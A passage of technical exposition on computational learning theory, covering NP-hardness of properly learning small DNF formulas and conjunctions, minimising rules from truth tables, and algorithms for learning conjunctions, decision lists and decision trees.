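The set cover samples can't be used to show that minimising the number of terms in a DNF is hard, because a single term fits them. Pitt and Valiant (1988) used graph colouring instead, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*. A graph is a set of vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A 3-colouring gives every vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a 3-colouring is NP-hard.

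The sample has one variable for each vertex of the graph. Vertex i becomes an input labelled 1, with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else. An edge between vertices i and j becomes an input labelled 0, with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else. The graph has a 3-colouring if and only if a DNF with at most three terms fits the sample.

Suppose the graph has a colouring in red, blue and yellow. Let the red term be the AND of the variables of all vertices that are not red, and define the blue and yellow terms in the same way. The input for vertex i has its only 0 at position i. If vertex i is red, the red term does not contain xi, so it is true on that input. Each vertex input therefore makes the term of its own colour true, and the DNF outputs 1. The two ends of an edge are never both red, so the red term contains the variable of at least one end. That variable is 0 on the edge's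 input, so the red term is false. The same holds for blue and yellow, so the DNF outputs 0 on every edge input.

For the other direction, suppose that a DNF with at most three terms fits. Each vertex input makes at least one term true, so we can colour each vertex by the first term that is true on its input. If this colouring were not proper, some edge would join vertices i and j with the same term T. Then T is true on the input for i, where xi is 0, and on the input for j, where xi is 1, so T contains neither xi nor NOT xi. By symmetry, it contains neither xj nor NOT xj. The edge's input has 1s in all other positions, just like the two vertex inputs, so T is also true on the edge's input. But that input has label 0, which contradicts the assumption that the DNF fits.

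The smallest interesting case is a triangle. The vertex inputs are 011, 101 and 110, and the edge inputs are 001, 010 and 100. Every vertex needs its own colour, so the construction gives (x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x2). This DNF outputs 1 when at least two variables are 1, which fits all six examples.

The complete graph on four vertices has an edge between every pair, so it needs four colours. Its sample has four inputs with label 1, one for each vertex (0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110), and six with label 0, which are the strings with exactly two 0s. If a DNF with three terms fit this sample, some term would be true on two of the inputs with label 1, say 0111 and 1011. That term could mention only x3 and x4, both without NOT, so it would also be true on 0011, which has label 0. No DNF with three terms therefore fits these ten examples, although one with four terms does. If we delete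 the edge between the last two vertices, and with it the example 1100, those vertices can share a colour, and (x2 AND x3 AND x4) OR (x1 AND x3 AND x4) OR (x1 AND x2) fits the remaining nine.

The proof works for any number of colours and the same number of terms, but it doesn't establish that the 2-term case is hard, because 2-colouring is easy. An algorithm can colour one vertex, give its neighbours the other colour, and continue until it has coloured everything or two neighbours have the same colour. Pitt and Valiant proved the 2-term case by using groups of vertices instead of edges, as Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*. The problem is then to decide whether the vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no group is all one colour, which is NP-hard for groups of three. Each group becomes an input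 with label 0 that has 0s at the positions of all its members, and the rest of the proof is the same.

A small example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Every two-colouring of the points leaves some line in a single colour, so no two-term DNF fits the resulting 14 examples. A one-term DNF is a conjunction, which the elimination algorithm fits in a single pass, so fitting becomes hard as soon as a second term is allowed.

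A consistent conjunction or decision tree is easy to find unless it must be short, but finding even one consistent DNF formula with at most three terms is NP-hard.

### From a fixed sample to random examples

A PAC learner draws random examples and may make some mistakes, but it must succeed for every distribution, including one that puts all its probability on the rows of a sample built from a graph.

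Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm A properly learns DNF formulas with at most three terms. To decide whether a graph has a 3-colouring, we build the sample and let D be the uniform distribution over its m rows. We run A with ε = 1/(2m) and δ = 1/2. Whenever A requests a random example, we draw a row from D and return it with its label. We stop A if it exceeds its polynomial time limit. We answer "yes" if A has output a DNF with at most three terms that fits all m rows, and "no" otherwise.

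If the graph has a 3-colouring, a DNF with three terms fits all the rows, so A's guarantee applies. With probability at least 1/2, A outputs a formula with error at most 1/(2m). A mistake on even one row would give an error of at least 1/m, so this formula is right on every row, and the answer is "yes". If the graph has no 3-colouring, no formula of the allowed form fits all the rows, so the check fails whatever A outputs, and the answer is "no".

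This procedure is an RP algorithm because it never wrongly answers "yes", finds a true "yes" at least half the time, and runs in polynomial time, since 1/ε is only 2m. For a graph with 100 vertices and 400 edges, m is 500 and ε is 0.001. Since 3-colouring is NP-hard, a proper learner for these formulas would put every problem in NP into RP, so no such learner exists unless RP = NP. The blog exposition *An Un-PAC-Learnable Problem* (2014) uses the same uniform distribution over the rows. Van Horn gives the general theorem that if deciding whether a class contains a consistent rule is NP-hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm learns the class properly unless RP = NP.

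Conjunctions remain learnable in polynomial time because the learner may output a long one. If the output must have at most k literals, with k part of the input, the same argument applies with set cover in place of 3-colouring. So no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn the class of conjunctions with at most k literals unless RP = NP.

The argument works only if the size of the output has a fixed limit. With ε = 1/(2m), a learner whose rule may grow in proportion to 1/ε can use m terms, enough for a separate term for every row with label 1. It could then fit the sample by memorising it, which would reveal nothing about the graph. Alekhnovich and colleagues therefore needed a more elaborate construction to show that proper learning of DNF formulas without a fixed number of terms is impossible in polynomial time unless RP = NP.

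The proof also uses an unusual distribution. In the example with 100 vertices, only 500 of the 2^100 inputs have positive probability, and each of those 500 has one or two 0s. The result therefore rules out a learner that works for all distributions, but one that works only for some, such as the uniform distribution over all inputs, could still exist. The result also depends on the required form of the rule. As Kearns and Valiant note in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), learning becomes possible in polynomial time if the rule may take another form.

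### When the input is the whole truth table

In the reductions above, the sample is tiny compared with the number of possible inputs. A circuit designer, by contrast, often knows the required output for all 2^n inputs and wants the smallest formula or circuit that produces it. The input to this problem is a truth table with N = 2^n entries, so an algorithm that is polynomial in N may take time exponential in n. Trying all 3^n conjunctions would be infeasible for a few hundred examples on 100 variables, but for a truth table it means only about N^1.6 candidates.

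The earlier reductions no longer work, because they use one variable for each set or vertex. The 3-SAT formula with 100 variables led to 200 Boolean variables, and a truth table on 200 variables has 2^200 entries, so no polynomial-time reduction could write it down. Between the two settings lies a table with blanks, which has N entries but leaves the label open for some inputs. It is a sample padded out to the length of a full table. The difficulty of finding the smallest rule depends on which of the three inputs the algorithm receives:

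| Rule to find | List of m examples | Table with blanks | Complete table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest conjunction | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Any DNF with at most three terms | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree with the fewest tests | NP-hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| DNF with the fewest terms | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Circuit with the fewest gates | NP-hard | NP-hard (randomised reduction) | unknown |

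A polynomial-time search can still be impractical. There are 27^n ways to choose three terms, or about N^4.8 for a table of N entries. For 20 variables, the table has about a million entries, but there are 4 × 10^28 candidate formulas.

Decision trees have a much better algorithm, which Sieling attributes to Guijarro, Lavín and Raghavan. It uses dynamic programming to find the smallest tree for each subcube. A subcube is the set of all inputs that share fixed values for some of the variables. Each variable is fixed to 0, fixed to 1 or free, so there are 3^n subcubes. The algorithm starts with subcubes that have no free variables and works up to the whole cube, storing each answer for use in larger subcubes. If the function is constant on a subcube, the smallest tree has no tests. Otherwise the tree must first test some free variable xi, and its size is one plus the sizes of the smallest trees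 for the two halves, xi = 0 and xi = 1. The algorithm picks the variable that minimizes this sum.

For the function x1 AND x2 on five variables, testing x1 at the root leaves one half where the function is constant and another where it equals x2, for a total of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 tests. If the root tests x3 instead, both halves still have to compute x1 AND x2, for a total of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The algorithm takes about n × 3^n steps. For 20 variables that is about 70 billion, which an ordinary computer can do. For 40 variables there are about 10^19 subcubes.

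The method also works with blanks if a subcube counts as constant whenever all its labels agree. It even works for a short list of examples, but there 3^n steps are exponential in the input length. The input length matters more than whether the function is completely known. Zantema and Bodlaender studied the problem of finding the smallest decision tree equivalent to a given one. The given tree determines every label, yet the problem is NP-hard, because a tree can be far shorter than its truth table. Sieling extended the hardness result to approximation within any constant factor.

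Dynamic programming works for trees because the two subtrees below a test are independent, so the algorithm can minimise each one separately. The terms of a DNF, however, can overlap, so whether a term is worth including depends on what the other terms already cover. Masek proved in the 1970s that finding the smallest DNF for a complete truth table is NP-hard, but never published the proof. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table* (Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues) gives a much simpler proof, which expresses a set cover problem with very few variables.

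The proof starts from a restricted form of set cover that is still NP-hard. The elements fall into three groups, and every set contains exactly one element from each group. With 60 elements and 100 sets, the translation for conjunctions would use 100 variables, but this one uses 24. Each element gets its own string of eight bits with exactly four 1s, and there are 70 such strings, enough for all 60 elements. An element's code has three blocks of eight bits, one per group, with its string in the block for its group and 0s in the other two. A set's code combines the codes of its three elements, so every block contains one element's string.

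An element's code fits inside a set's code if the set's code has a 1 everywhere the element's code does. This happens exactly when the element belongs to the set. If the element does not belong, the set's code has a different string in the element's block, and when two different strings have four 1s each, neither fits inside the other.

We now define a table with blanks on the 24 variables. The elements' codes have label 1, every other input that fits inside some set's code is blank, and all remaining inputs have label 0. Then k sets cover all the elements if and only if a DNF with k terms fits the table. Given a cover, we turn each set into the AND of NOT xj over all positions j where its code has a 0. This term is true exactly on the inputs that fit inside the set's code, so it is never true on an input with label 0. Since the sets cover every element, at least one term is true on each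 element's code.

Conversely, a DNF with at most k terms that fits the table gives a cover with at most k sets. For each term, the input with the most 1s that makes the term true does not have label 0, so it fits inside the code of some set. That set contains every element whose code makes the term true. Choosing one such set for each term gives the cover.

The table has 2^24 entries, about 17 million. In general its length is polynomial in the number of elements, because the number of variables grows only logarithmically.

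Allender and colleagues then fill in the blanks with a method due to Gimpel, which adds two variables and turns each blank into a 1 that needs its own term. The values of the new variables depend on whether the blank's input has an odd or even number of 1s. The entries for any two blanks therefore differ either in both new variables or in at least two of the old ones, and any term true on both would also be true on an entry with label 0. These extra terms do not help to cover the codes of the elements. With b blanks, the smallest DNF for the completed table has exactly b more terms than the smallest one for the table with blanks, so either size gives the other.

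Allender and colleagues note that deciding whether k terms are enough takes polynomial time when k grows no faster than the square root of n. They left the case k = n open.

### The smallest circuit

A circuit can reuse a gate's output, so it is often much smaller than any DNF or tree for the same function. The *Minimum Circuit Size Problem* (MCSP) is to decide whether a function given by its complete truth table has a circuit with at most k gates. It is in NP because we can check a proposed circuit by running it on all N inputs.

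MCSP is probably hard, since no polynomial-time algorithm solves it under standard cryptographic assumptions. Cryptographers build functions with small circuits that look random to any fast test, whereas a truly random function almost always needs a circuit with about 2^n/n gates, so a fast algorithm for MCSP would distinguish the two. This does not prove that MCSP is NP-hard, and Allender and colleagues cite Kabanets and Cai for evidence that a proof will not be straightforward. A reduction has to turn each "no" instance of some NP-hard problem into the truth table of a function that has no small circuit, and proving that a particular function has no small circuit is one of the hardest tasks in complexity theory.

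NP-hardness has been easier to prove for tables with blanks. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), Hirahara proved that finding the smallest circuit for such a table is NP-hard under randomised reductions. The proof builds random functions into the table and shows that no small circuit can hold information about many of them at once. A polynomial-time algorithm for tables with blanks would imply RP = NP. Ilango had earlier ruled out such an algorithm by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT refuted that hypothesis, but Hirahara's theorem does not depend on it.

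Whether MCSP, the version of the problem with complete tables, is NP-hard still appears to be open. Fortnow's selection from OpenAI's mathematical results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October. Some concern how large circuits of restricted kinds must be, but none settles this question.

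## Fast algorithms that find a small enough rule

A learner does not need the shortest consistent rule, which is NP-hard to find for many classes. By the Occam bound, a fast algorithm is good enough if the rule it finds becomes much shorter than the list of labels as the sample grows. Conjunctions and decision lists have polynomial-time algorithms of this kind. Decision trees have one that is slower than polynomial time but far faster than trying every tree.

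### Elimination for conjunctions

Elimination outputs the AND of all the literals that are true on every example with label 1. The first example with label 1 removes exactly n of the 2n literals, one from each pair xi and NOT xi, so the output has at most n literals. If some conjunction fits the sample, the output includes all its literals, because they are true on every example with label 1. The output is therefore 0 wherever that conjunction is 0, so it fits the examples with label 0 even though the algorithm does not use them.

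Since the output is one of 3^n conjunctions, (1/ε)(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough. Juba and Basich compare this with an older analysis that considers one literal at a time. There, a surviving literal does harm only if it is false on more than a fraction ε/(2n) of random inputs whose true label is 1. Ruling out all harmful literals takes (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln(1/δ)) examples. For n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the older bound is about 488,000 examples, and the bound from counting conjunctions is 22,065.

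Both numbers grow at least in proportion to n, no matter how short the target is. If the target has five literals out of a possible 2,000, elimination may still output hundreds, because it removes a literal only when an example with label 1 contradicts it.

### Greedy cover for short conjunctions

Haussler's method shortens the output of elimination by applying the greedy method for set cover to the surviving literals:

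1. Run elimination and keep the surviving literals.
2. Choose the literal that rules out the most label-0 examples by being false on them, and remove those examples.
3. Repeat step 2 until no label-0 examples remain.
4. Output the AND of the chosen literals.

In the seven-example sample, the algorithm takes x3 first because it rules out four of the six label-0 examples, more than any other surviving literal. That leaves the inputs 01111 and 10111. Only x1 rules out the first and only x2 rules out the second, so the output is x1 AND x2 AND x3. This rule has three literals, one more than the minimum.

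The excess can be larger, but it is bounded. Suppose some s literals together rule out every label-0 example. At any stage, they also rule out all the examples that remain, so at least one of them rules out at least a fraction 1/s of those. The greedy choice rules out at least as many. After t steps, at most m(1 − 1/s)^t of the m label-0 examples remain, which is less than m × e^(−t/s). Once t reaches s ln m, fewer than one example remains, so there are none left. The output therefore has at most s ln m literals, rounded up, which is at most s(ln m + 1).

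A larger version of the running example comes close to this limit. In it, x1 and x2 rule out two separate sets of 1,023 label-0 examples each. Ten more variables rule out 1,024, 512, 256 and so on down to 2 of these examples. Each of the ten rules out equally many examples from the two sets, and no two of them rule out the same example. At every stage, the next of these variables rules out one more of the remaining examples than x1 or x2 does. The greedy method therefore takes all ten and outputs ten literals instead of two, compared with a limit of 16.

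For a target with five literals, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the Occam bound gives these sample sizes:

| Variables | Elimination | Greedy cover | Shortest conjunction (NP-hard to find) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,065 | about 7,700 | 869 |
| 10,000 | 219,815 | about 10,800 | 1,146 |
| 1,000,000 | about 22 million | about 15,600 | 1,562 |

The greedy column gives the m that solves the condition when the rule has 5(ln m + 1) literals, each taking 11, 15 or 21 bits. A thousandfold increase in the number of variables roughly doubles the data that greedy cover needs, because extra variables only add bits to each literal. Finding the exact minimum would reduce the data needed by a further factor of about nine or ten.

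Greedy cover also keeps elimination's guarantee, because its output is still one of the 3^n conjunctions. With 1,000 variables, the separate guarantee for short targets is better for targets of up to 13 literals. The user does not need to know s to benefit. Suppose the algorithm returns 12 literals from 5,000 random examples on 1,000 variables. A code with 10 bits for the number of literals and 11 for each literal describes the rule in 142 bits, so with 99 per cent confidence the rule's error is at most 2.1 per cent.

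Elimination never deletes a literal of the target, so its rule never outputs 1 where the target outputs 0, as Valiant's original definition required. The shorter greedy rule can wrongly output either 0 or 1. If the target in the running example is the five-literal conjunction, then x1 AND x2 AND x3 wrongly outputs 1 on 11100.

No polynomial-time algorithm can improve much on the factor ln m unless P = NP. Dinur and Steurer proved in 2014 that, for every constant α > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish set cover instances that have a cover of k sets from those whose covers all need more than (1 − α)k ln m sets, where m is the number of elements. An algorithm that always came within a factor of (1 − α) ln m of the minimum would distinguish them. The reduction from set cover to conjunctions preserves the exact minimum size, so the same limit applies to the shortest conjunction.

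The logarithm comes from how such proofs build their instances. They take a block of N elements and split it into d equal parts in many different random-looking ways. Parts from different splits overlap like random sets, so each covers only about 1/d of the elements still uncovered, and covering the whole block takes about d ln N of them. With d = 10 and N = 100,000, ten parts from the same split cover the block, but about 109 are needed if they come from different splits. The reduction arranges the instance so that a solution to the original problem supplies parts from the same split, and if there is no solution, most blocks need parts from different splits.

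### Decision lists

A decision list is a sequence of rules of the form "if this literal is true, output this label", followed by a default label. The first rule whose literal is true decides the output. For example, "if x1 output 0, else if x2 output 1, else if x3 output 1, else output 0" computes NOT x1 AND (x2 OR x3). Neither a single AND nor a single OR of literals can compute this function. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the class and gave a greedy algorithm that fits it:

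1. If all remaining examples have the same label, output that label as the default and stop.
2. Otherwise, find a literal that is true on at least one remaining example and whose true examples all have the same label. Juba and Basich call such a literal *useful*. If there is none, report that no decision list fits.
3. Add the rule "if this literal is true, output that label", remove the examples on which the literal is true, and return to step 1.

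In the seven-example sample, NOT x1 is true on three examples, all with label 0. Once those are removed, NOT x2 is true on the other three examples with label 0, and only 11111 remains. The resulting rule is "if NOT x1 output 0, else if NOT x2 output 0, else output 1", which is again x1 AND x2.

An early choice cannot block a later one here, although this is a common reason greedy algorithms fail. Suppose some decision list L fits the sample. L then also fits the examples that remain after any number of steps. If these examples do not all have the same label, some rule of L must apply to at least one of them. The first such rule labels every remaining example on which its literal is true, because no earlier rule applies to any of them. Those examples therefore all have the same label, so the literal is useful. Step 2 thus finds a useful literal whenever a fitting list exists, whichever useful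 literals the algorithm chose before.

The algorithm can also show that no list fits the data. For example, if 00 and 11 have label 0 while 01 and 10 have label 1, every literal is true on one example of each label, so the algorithm stops at once.

Each variable appears in at most one rule, so a list has at most n rules. For example, after the algorithm removes the examples with x3 = 1, NOT x3 is true of all the rest. A rule that tests NOT x3 would then be useful only if those examples all had the same label, and in that case the algorithm has already stopped. For n = 1,000, each rule takes 11 bits for the literal and one for the label, so a list takes at most 12,001 bits. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires about 166,000 examples, compared with 22,065 for conjunctions.

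The order of the choices affects only the length of the list. Rivest suggests taking the literal that explains the most examples, but notes that finding the shortest consistent list is NP-hard. In the running example, this strategy takes NOT x3 first and ends with three rules instead of two, as greedy cover does. The set cover samples also give a direct proof that finding the shortest list is NP-hard, because any consistent rule must use variables that correspond to a cover, and a list with fewer than k rules uses fewer than k variables.

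Rivest also allows each rule to test a term of up to k literals. The algorithm and the argument that it never gets stuck stay the same, with terms in place of literals. With k = 2, the list "if x1 AND x2 output 0, else if NOT x1 AND NOT x2 output 0, else output 1" fits the four examples above. Lists with terms of up to k literals can represent every decision tree of depth at most k. They can also represent every DNF whose terms have at most k literals, since each term can become a rule that outputs 1, with 0 as the default.

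For fixed k the running time is polynomial, but the number of terms grows like n^k. With 100 variables, there are 200 terms of one literal and 20,000 terms of at most two. A list may use each term once, so the bound requires about 12,600 examples for k = 1 and about 4.4 million for k = 2. Without any limit on k, the algorithm could memorise the sample by giving every example its own rule.

### The rank of a decision tree

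A decision list of single literals is a decision tree in which every test has a leaf on at least one side. *Learning decision trees from random examples* (Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989) uses a tree's *rank* to measure how far it departs from this shape. A leaf has rank 0. If the two subtrees below a tree's first test have different ranks, the tree's rank is the larger one. If they have the same rank, the tree's rank is one higher. A list with at least one test has rank 1, however long it is, and a complete tree of depth d has rank d.

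One example is a tree with seven leaves that tests x1 at the root. If x1 = 0, it tests x2, then outputs 0 if x2 = 0 and x3 otherwise. If x1 = 1, it tests x2, then outputs x3 or x4 depending on x2. In the x1 = 0 branch, the test of x3 has two leaves below it, so its rank is 1. The test of x2 above it has subtrees of rank 0 and 1, so its rank is also 1. In the x1 = 1 branch, the tests of x3 and x4 both have rank 1, so the test of x2 above them has rank 2. The root has subtrees of rank 1 and 2, so the whole tree has rank 2.

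A tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves. This is true for r = 0, since every tree has a leaf. For larger r, moving from the root into a subtree of rank r for as long as there is one leads to a test whose two subtrees both have rank r − 1. By induction each of these subtrees has at least 2^(r−1) leaves, so the whole tree has at least 2^r. A tree with s leaves therefore has rank at most log2 s. Since log2 7 is about 2.8, a tree with seven leaves has rank at most 2.

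The algorithm searches for a tree of small rank instead of a small tree. FIND(S, r) takes a sample S and returns a consistent tree of rank at most r, or reports that none exists:

1. If all examples in S have the same label, return a leaf with that label.
2. If r = 0, report failure.
3. For each variable that takes both values in S, split S into the examples where the variable is 0 and those where it is 1. Call FIND on both halves with rank r − 1.
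   - If both calls succeed, join the two trees below a test of this variable and return the result.
   - If exactly one succeeds, call FIND on the other half again with rank r. Return the joined tree if this succeeds, and report failure if it does not.
   - If both fail, go on to the next variable.
4. If no variable works, report failure.

The second case in step 3 keeps the search fast. When one half has a tree of rank r − 1 and the other has none of rank r, the algorithm rejects the whole sample S without trying another variable. This is safe because any tree that fits S also fits each half, so if one half has no tree of rank r, neither does S. As with decision lists, choosing a variable that works on one side never rules out a solution.

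To find the minimum rank, the algorithm tries r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The seven examples include both labels, so r = 0 fails. With r = 1, suppose the algorithm tries x1 first. The half with x1 = 0 contains only label 0, so it becomes a leaf. The other half has both labels and fails at rank 0, so the algorithm calls FIND on it again at rank 1. Splitting that half on x2 gives two leaves and completes the smallest tree. If the algorithm had tried x3 first, it would have found a leaf for x3 = 0, committed to that choice, and finished with three tests. Both trees have rank 1, since rank does not distinguish a short list from a long one.

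### The running time of the rank algorithm

Let T(i, r) be the longest time that FIND needs for m examples when i variables still take both values. It tries at most i variables and makes two calls at rank r − 1 for each, with one variable fewer. It makes at most one repeated call at rank r, because it stops after that call. So

T(i, r) ≤ c m n + 2i T(i − 1, r − 1) + T(i − 1, r)

for some constant c. The last term can be expanded in the same way, down to i = 0. The total number of calls at rank r − 1 is then at most 2i + 2(i − 1) + … + 2 = i(i + 1). Each extra unit of rank therefore multiplies the time by at most about (n + 1)², and Ehrenfeucht and Haussler obtain a bound proportional to m(n + 1)^(2r). If some tree with s leaves fits the sample, the minimum rank is at most log2 s, and the time is n^O(log s).

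For 100 variables and a target with eight leaves, r is at most 3, and the bound is about 10^12 steps per example. Dynamic programming over subcubes finds the exact minimum, but it would have to consider 3^100 of them, about 5 × 10^47. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) report in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* that no known algorithm improves on 2^O(n) time when the learner must match the target's size exactly.

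The faster search may return a longer rule than the smallest one. A tree of rank r on n variables has at most 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, r) leaves, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i variables out of n. This follows by induction, because the two subtrees below the root have at most n − 1 variables left and at most one of them has rank r. For n = 100 and r = 3, the limit is 166,751 leaves, although the smallest consistent tree may have eight. With that limit, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's sample bound at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 is about 100 million examples. A learner that always found a tree with at most eight leaves could describe it in 72 bits and would need 1,104 examples.

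Loose counting might explain part of the gap, but not most of it. Simon (1990) proved in *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees* that the VC dimension of trees of rank at most r is exactly that sum. The lower limit that Li and colleagues quote then implies that learning every tree of rank 3 on 100 variables requires more than 104,000 examples in the worst case. This requirement depends on the whole class of rank-3 trees, even when the target is one of the few with eight leaves.

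Ehrenfeucht and Haussler asked whether a comparably fast algorithm could learn from a number of examples polynomial in n and s. Klivans and Servedio partly answer this in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*. The number of examples their learner needs grows only with log n, but exponentially in roughly the cube root of s. Its running time has an exponent of about the cube root of s instead of log s, which makes it much slower for large trees.

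Blum found another way to get the same running time. In a tree of rank r, always moving to the subtree of smaller rank reaches a leaf after at most r tests, because each move lowers the rank by at least one. The tests on this path form a term of at most r literals. Blum's construction makes "if this term is true, output the leaf's label" the first rule of a list, removes the leaf and the test above it, and repeats with the smaller tree. A tree with s leaves has rank at most log2 s, so it becomes a list of s − 1 rules and a default, with terms of at most log2 s literals. Rivest's algorithm with k = log2 s can therefore fit every sample that such a tree labels, although it outputs a list of rules rather than a decision tree.

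### Why the exponent has stayed at log s

The time n^O(log s) is polynomial in n when s is fixed. If s grows with n, so does the exponent. With s = n, the factor (n + 1)^(2 log2 s) is about 7 × 10^9 at n = 16 and 6 × 10^21 at n = 64. Theorists call this growth *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that it is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than 2^n.

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) still gives n^O(log s) as the best known bound for learning trees from random examples under arbitrary distributions. Much of the difficulty comes from a simpler class, the *k-juntas*, which are functions that depend on at most k of the n variables. A tree with at most 2^k leaves can compute any k-junta. The known way to learn a k-junta under any distribution is to try every set of k variables and check whether some function of them fits the sample.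 With 1,000 variables and k = 10, there are about 3 × 10^23 sets to try, although the tree needs at most 1,024 leaves. A polynomial-time algorithm for trees would have to find the relevant variables without trying the sets one by one.

Partial progress can be hard to recognise. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the label is 1 when an odd number of the ten relevant variables are 1. Then any nine variables, relevant or not, reveal nothing about the label, so testing nine of the relevant variables gives a learner the same statistics as testing nine irrelevant ones.

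This obstacle leads to a proof for a restricted kind of learner, which Servedio's survey describes. A *statistical query* learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the approximate probability that a random labelled example has some property, such as "x3 is 1 and the label is 0". *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1994 theorem that such a learner needs time n^Ω(log n) for trees of polynomial size, with no assumption about P and NP. Most known PAC algorithms have a statistical query version. The main exception fits an odd-or-even rule by solving linear equations, which works only if the labels follow such a rule exactly. For learners in general, Vardi shows that the exponent cannot be improved much under an assumption from cryptography.

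### Trees when the inputs are uniform

All these algorithms work for every distribution of inputs. If the inputs are uniform, meaning that every string of n bits is equally likely, the deep branches of a decision tree matter little. A random input reaches a given node at depth d with probability 2^(−d), and a tree with s leaves has at most s nodes at that depth. Cutting the tree off at depth log2(s/ε) therefore changes the output on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Under an arbitrary distribution, every input might follow the longest branch, so the same cut could make the tree very inaccurate.

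Mehta and Raghavan used dynamic programming in this setting in 2002. For s = 8 and ε = 0.05, depth 8 is enough, so on 100 variables the algorithm needs to consider only the roughly 5 × 10^13 subcubes with at most eight fixed variables. Its general running time is n^O(log(s/ε)), no better than the rank algorithm's, but its output is smaller, with at most s leaves, and it needs fewer examples. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, put the number of examples at a polynomial in s and 1/ε, multiplied by log n.

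Membership queries save more time. They let the learner estimate the *influence* of a variable, which is the probability that redrawing its value changes the output. The learner takes a random input, redraws one bit, and compares the two labels. Random examples do not allow this direct test because they rarely include two inputs that differ in a single bit.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues showed in 2021 that any tree can be pruned, with little loss of accuracy, until every variable it tests has substantial influence at that point. Their algorithm therefore tries only the most influential variables at each node. The number of these is polynomial in log(s/ε), while the rank algorithm tries up to n variables. With depth about log(s/ε), there are roughly (log(s/ε))^O(log(s/ε)) = (s/ε)^O(log log(s/ε)) combinations. When s and 1/ε are polynomial in n, the total time is n^O(log log n). The output is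 still a tree, and the method also works when no tree fits the labels exactly. Kushilevitz and Mansour had earlier learned polynomial-size trees in polynomial time from the same kind of queries, but their output is not a tree.

### Greedy tree building and product distributions

The programs that practitioners use to build trees, such as ID3, C4.5 and CART, choose a test for the root, then one for each branch, and never reconsider a choice. Blanc, Lange and Tan analysed a version that chooses tests by influence. It starts with a single leaf and scores each leaf by the probability that an input reaches it times the largest influence of any variable there. At each step it replaces the highest-scoring leaf with a test of that variable, and it stops when the tree's error is at most ε. If some tree with s leaves computes the function and inputs are uniform, the result has at most s^O(log(s/ε)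 log(1/ε)) leaves. They also found functions with trees of s leaves for which this method builds a tree of nearly s^(log s) leaves, so it cannot guarantee a tree of size polynomial in s.

Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, extended the analysis to every *product distribution*. In a product distribution the variables are independent, but each may have its own probability of being 1. Let D be the depth of the best tree for the target and Δ its average depth, meaning the expected number of tests on a random input. They prove that the greedy tree has at most

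max( (eΔ/(εD))^(ΔD), e^(ΔD) )

leaves. For a complete tree with s leaves, D and Δ both equal log2 s, and the bound becomes (e/ε)^((log2 s)²). The proof follows the total influence of all variables, averaged over the leaves. This total is never smaller than the tree's error, it starts at no more than Δ, and every split reduces it by the score of the leaf that the algorithm splits. The learner needs queries, but it does not need to know s or D in advance.

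The bound is a weak prediction of actual sizes. For a complete tree with eight leaves and ε = 0.05, it allows about 4 × 10^15 leaves. But such a tree tests at most seven variables, and the greedy method never splits on a variable without influence, so its output has at most 2^7 = 128 leaves. At this ε, the bound is lower than the one from counting variables only for complete trees with at least 512 leaves. It is never lower for a decision list with D tests, because Δ is at least 1 and e^D is already larger than 2^D. Rivest's algorithm handles decision lists directly, without any assumption about the inputs.

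Practical programs also choose variables differently from the method in the theorem. ID3, C4.5 and CART choose the test that makes the labels on each side most uniform, which they can measure on ordinary examples. Moakhar and colleagues describe these measures as closely related to influence. Under uniform inputs, the measures and influence rank variables in the same order if switching a variable from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Otherwise, the rankings can differ completely. If the label is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ, both variables have influence 1/2 and every other variable has influence 0. But splitting on x1, like splitting on an irrelevant variable, leaves equal shares of both labels on each side. The greedy method with queries finds the right tree after three tests, but a program that applies these measures to random examples has no basis for choosing x1 for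 its first test.

Independence is also a strong assumption about real data, since a patient's symptoms, for example, tend to occur together. A *testable* learner first checks its data against such an assumption and may refuse to answer. It must accept, with high probability, when the inputs are uniform, and whenever it accepts, its rule must be nearly as accurate as the best tree with s leaves. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a testable learner that uses queries and outputs a tree. It runs in time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), so the check removes most of the speedup from queries.

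## Rule classes where even a near-minimum is hard to find

Greedy cover finds a conjunction within a factor of about ln m of the shortest. A learner could tolerate a much longer rule, such as one of size s^3, where s is the minimum. A fast algorithm that always found a consistent rule of that size would still be an Occam algorithm, because its output would not grow with the sample. For finite automata, decision trees and DNF formulas, there is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do even this when the answer must have the same form as the target.

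### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the automaton outputs 1 if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The size of an automaton is its number of states.

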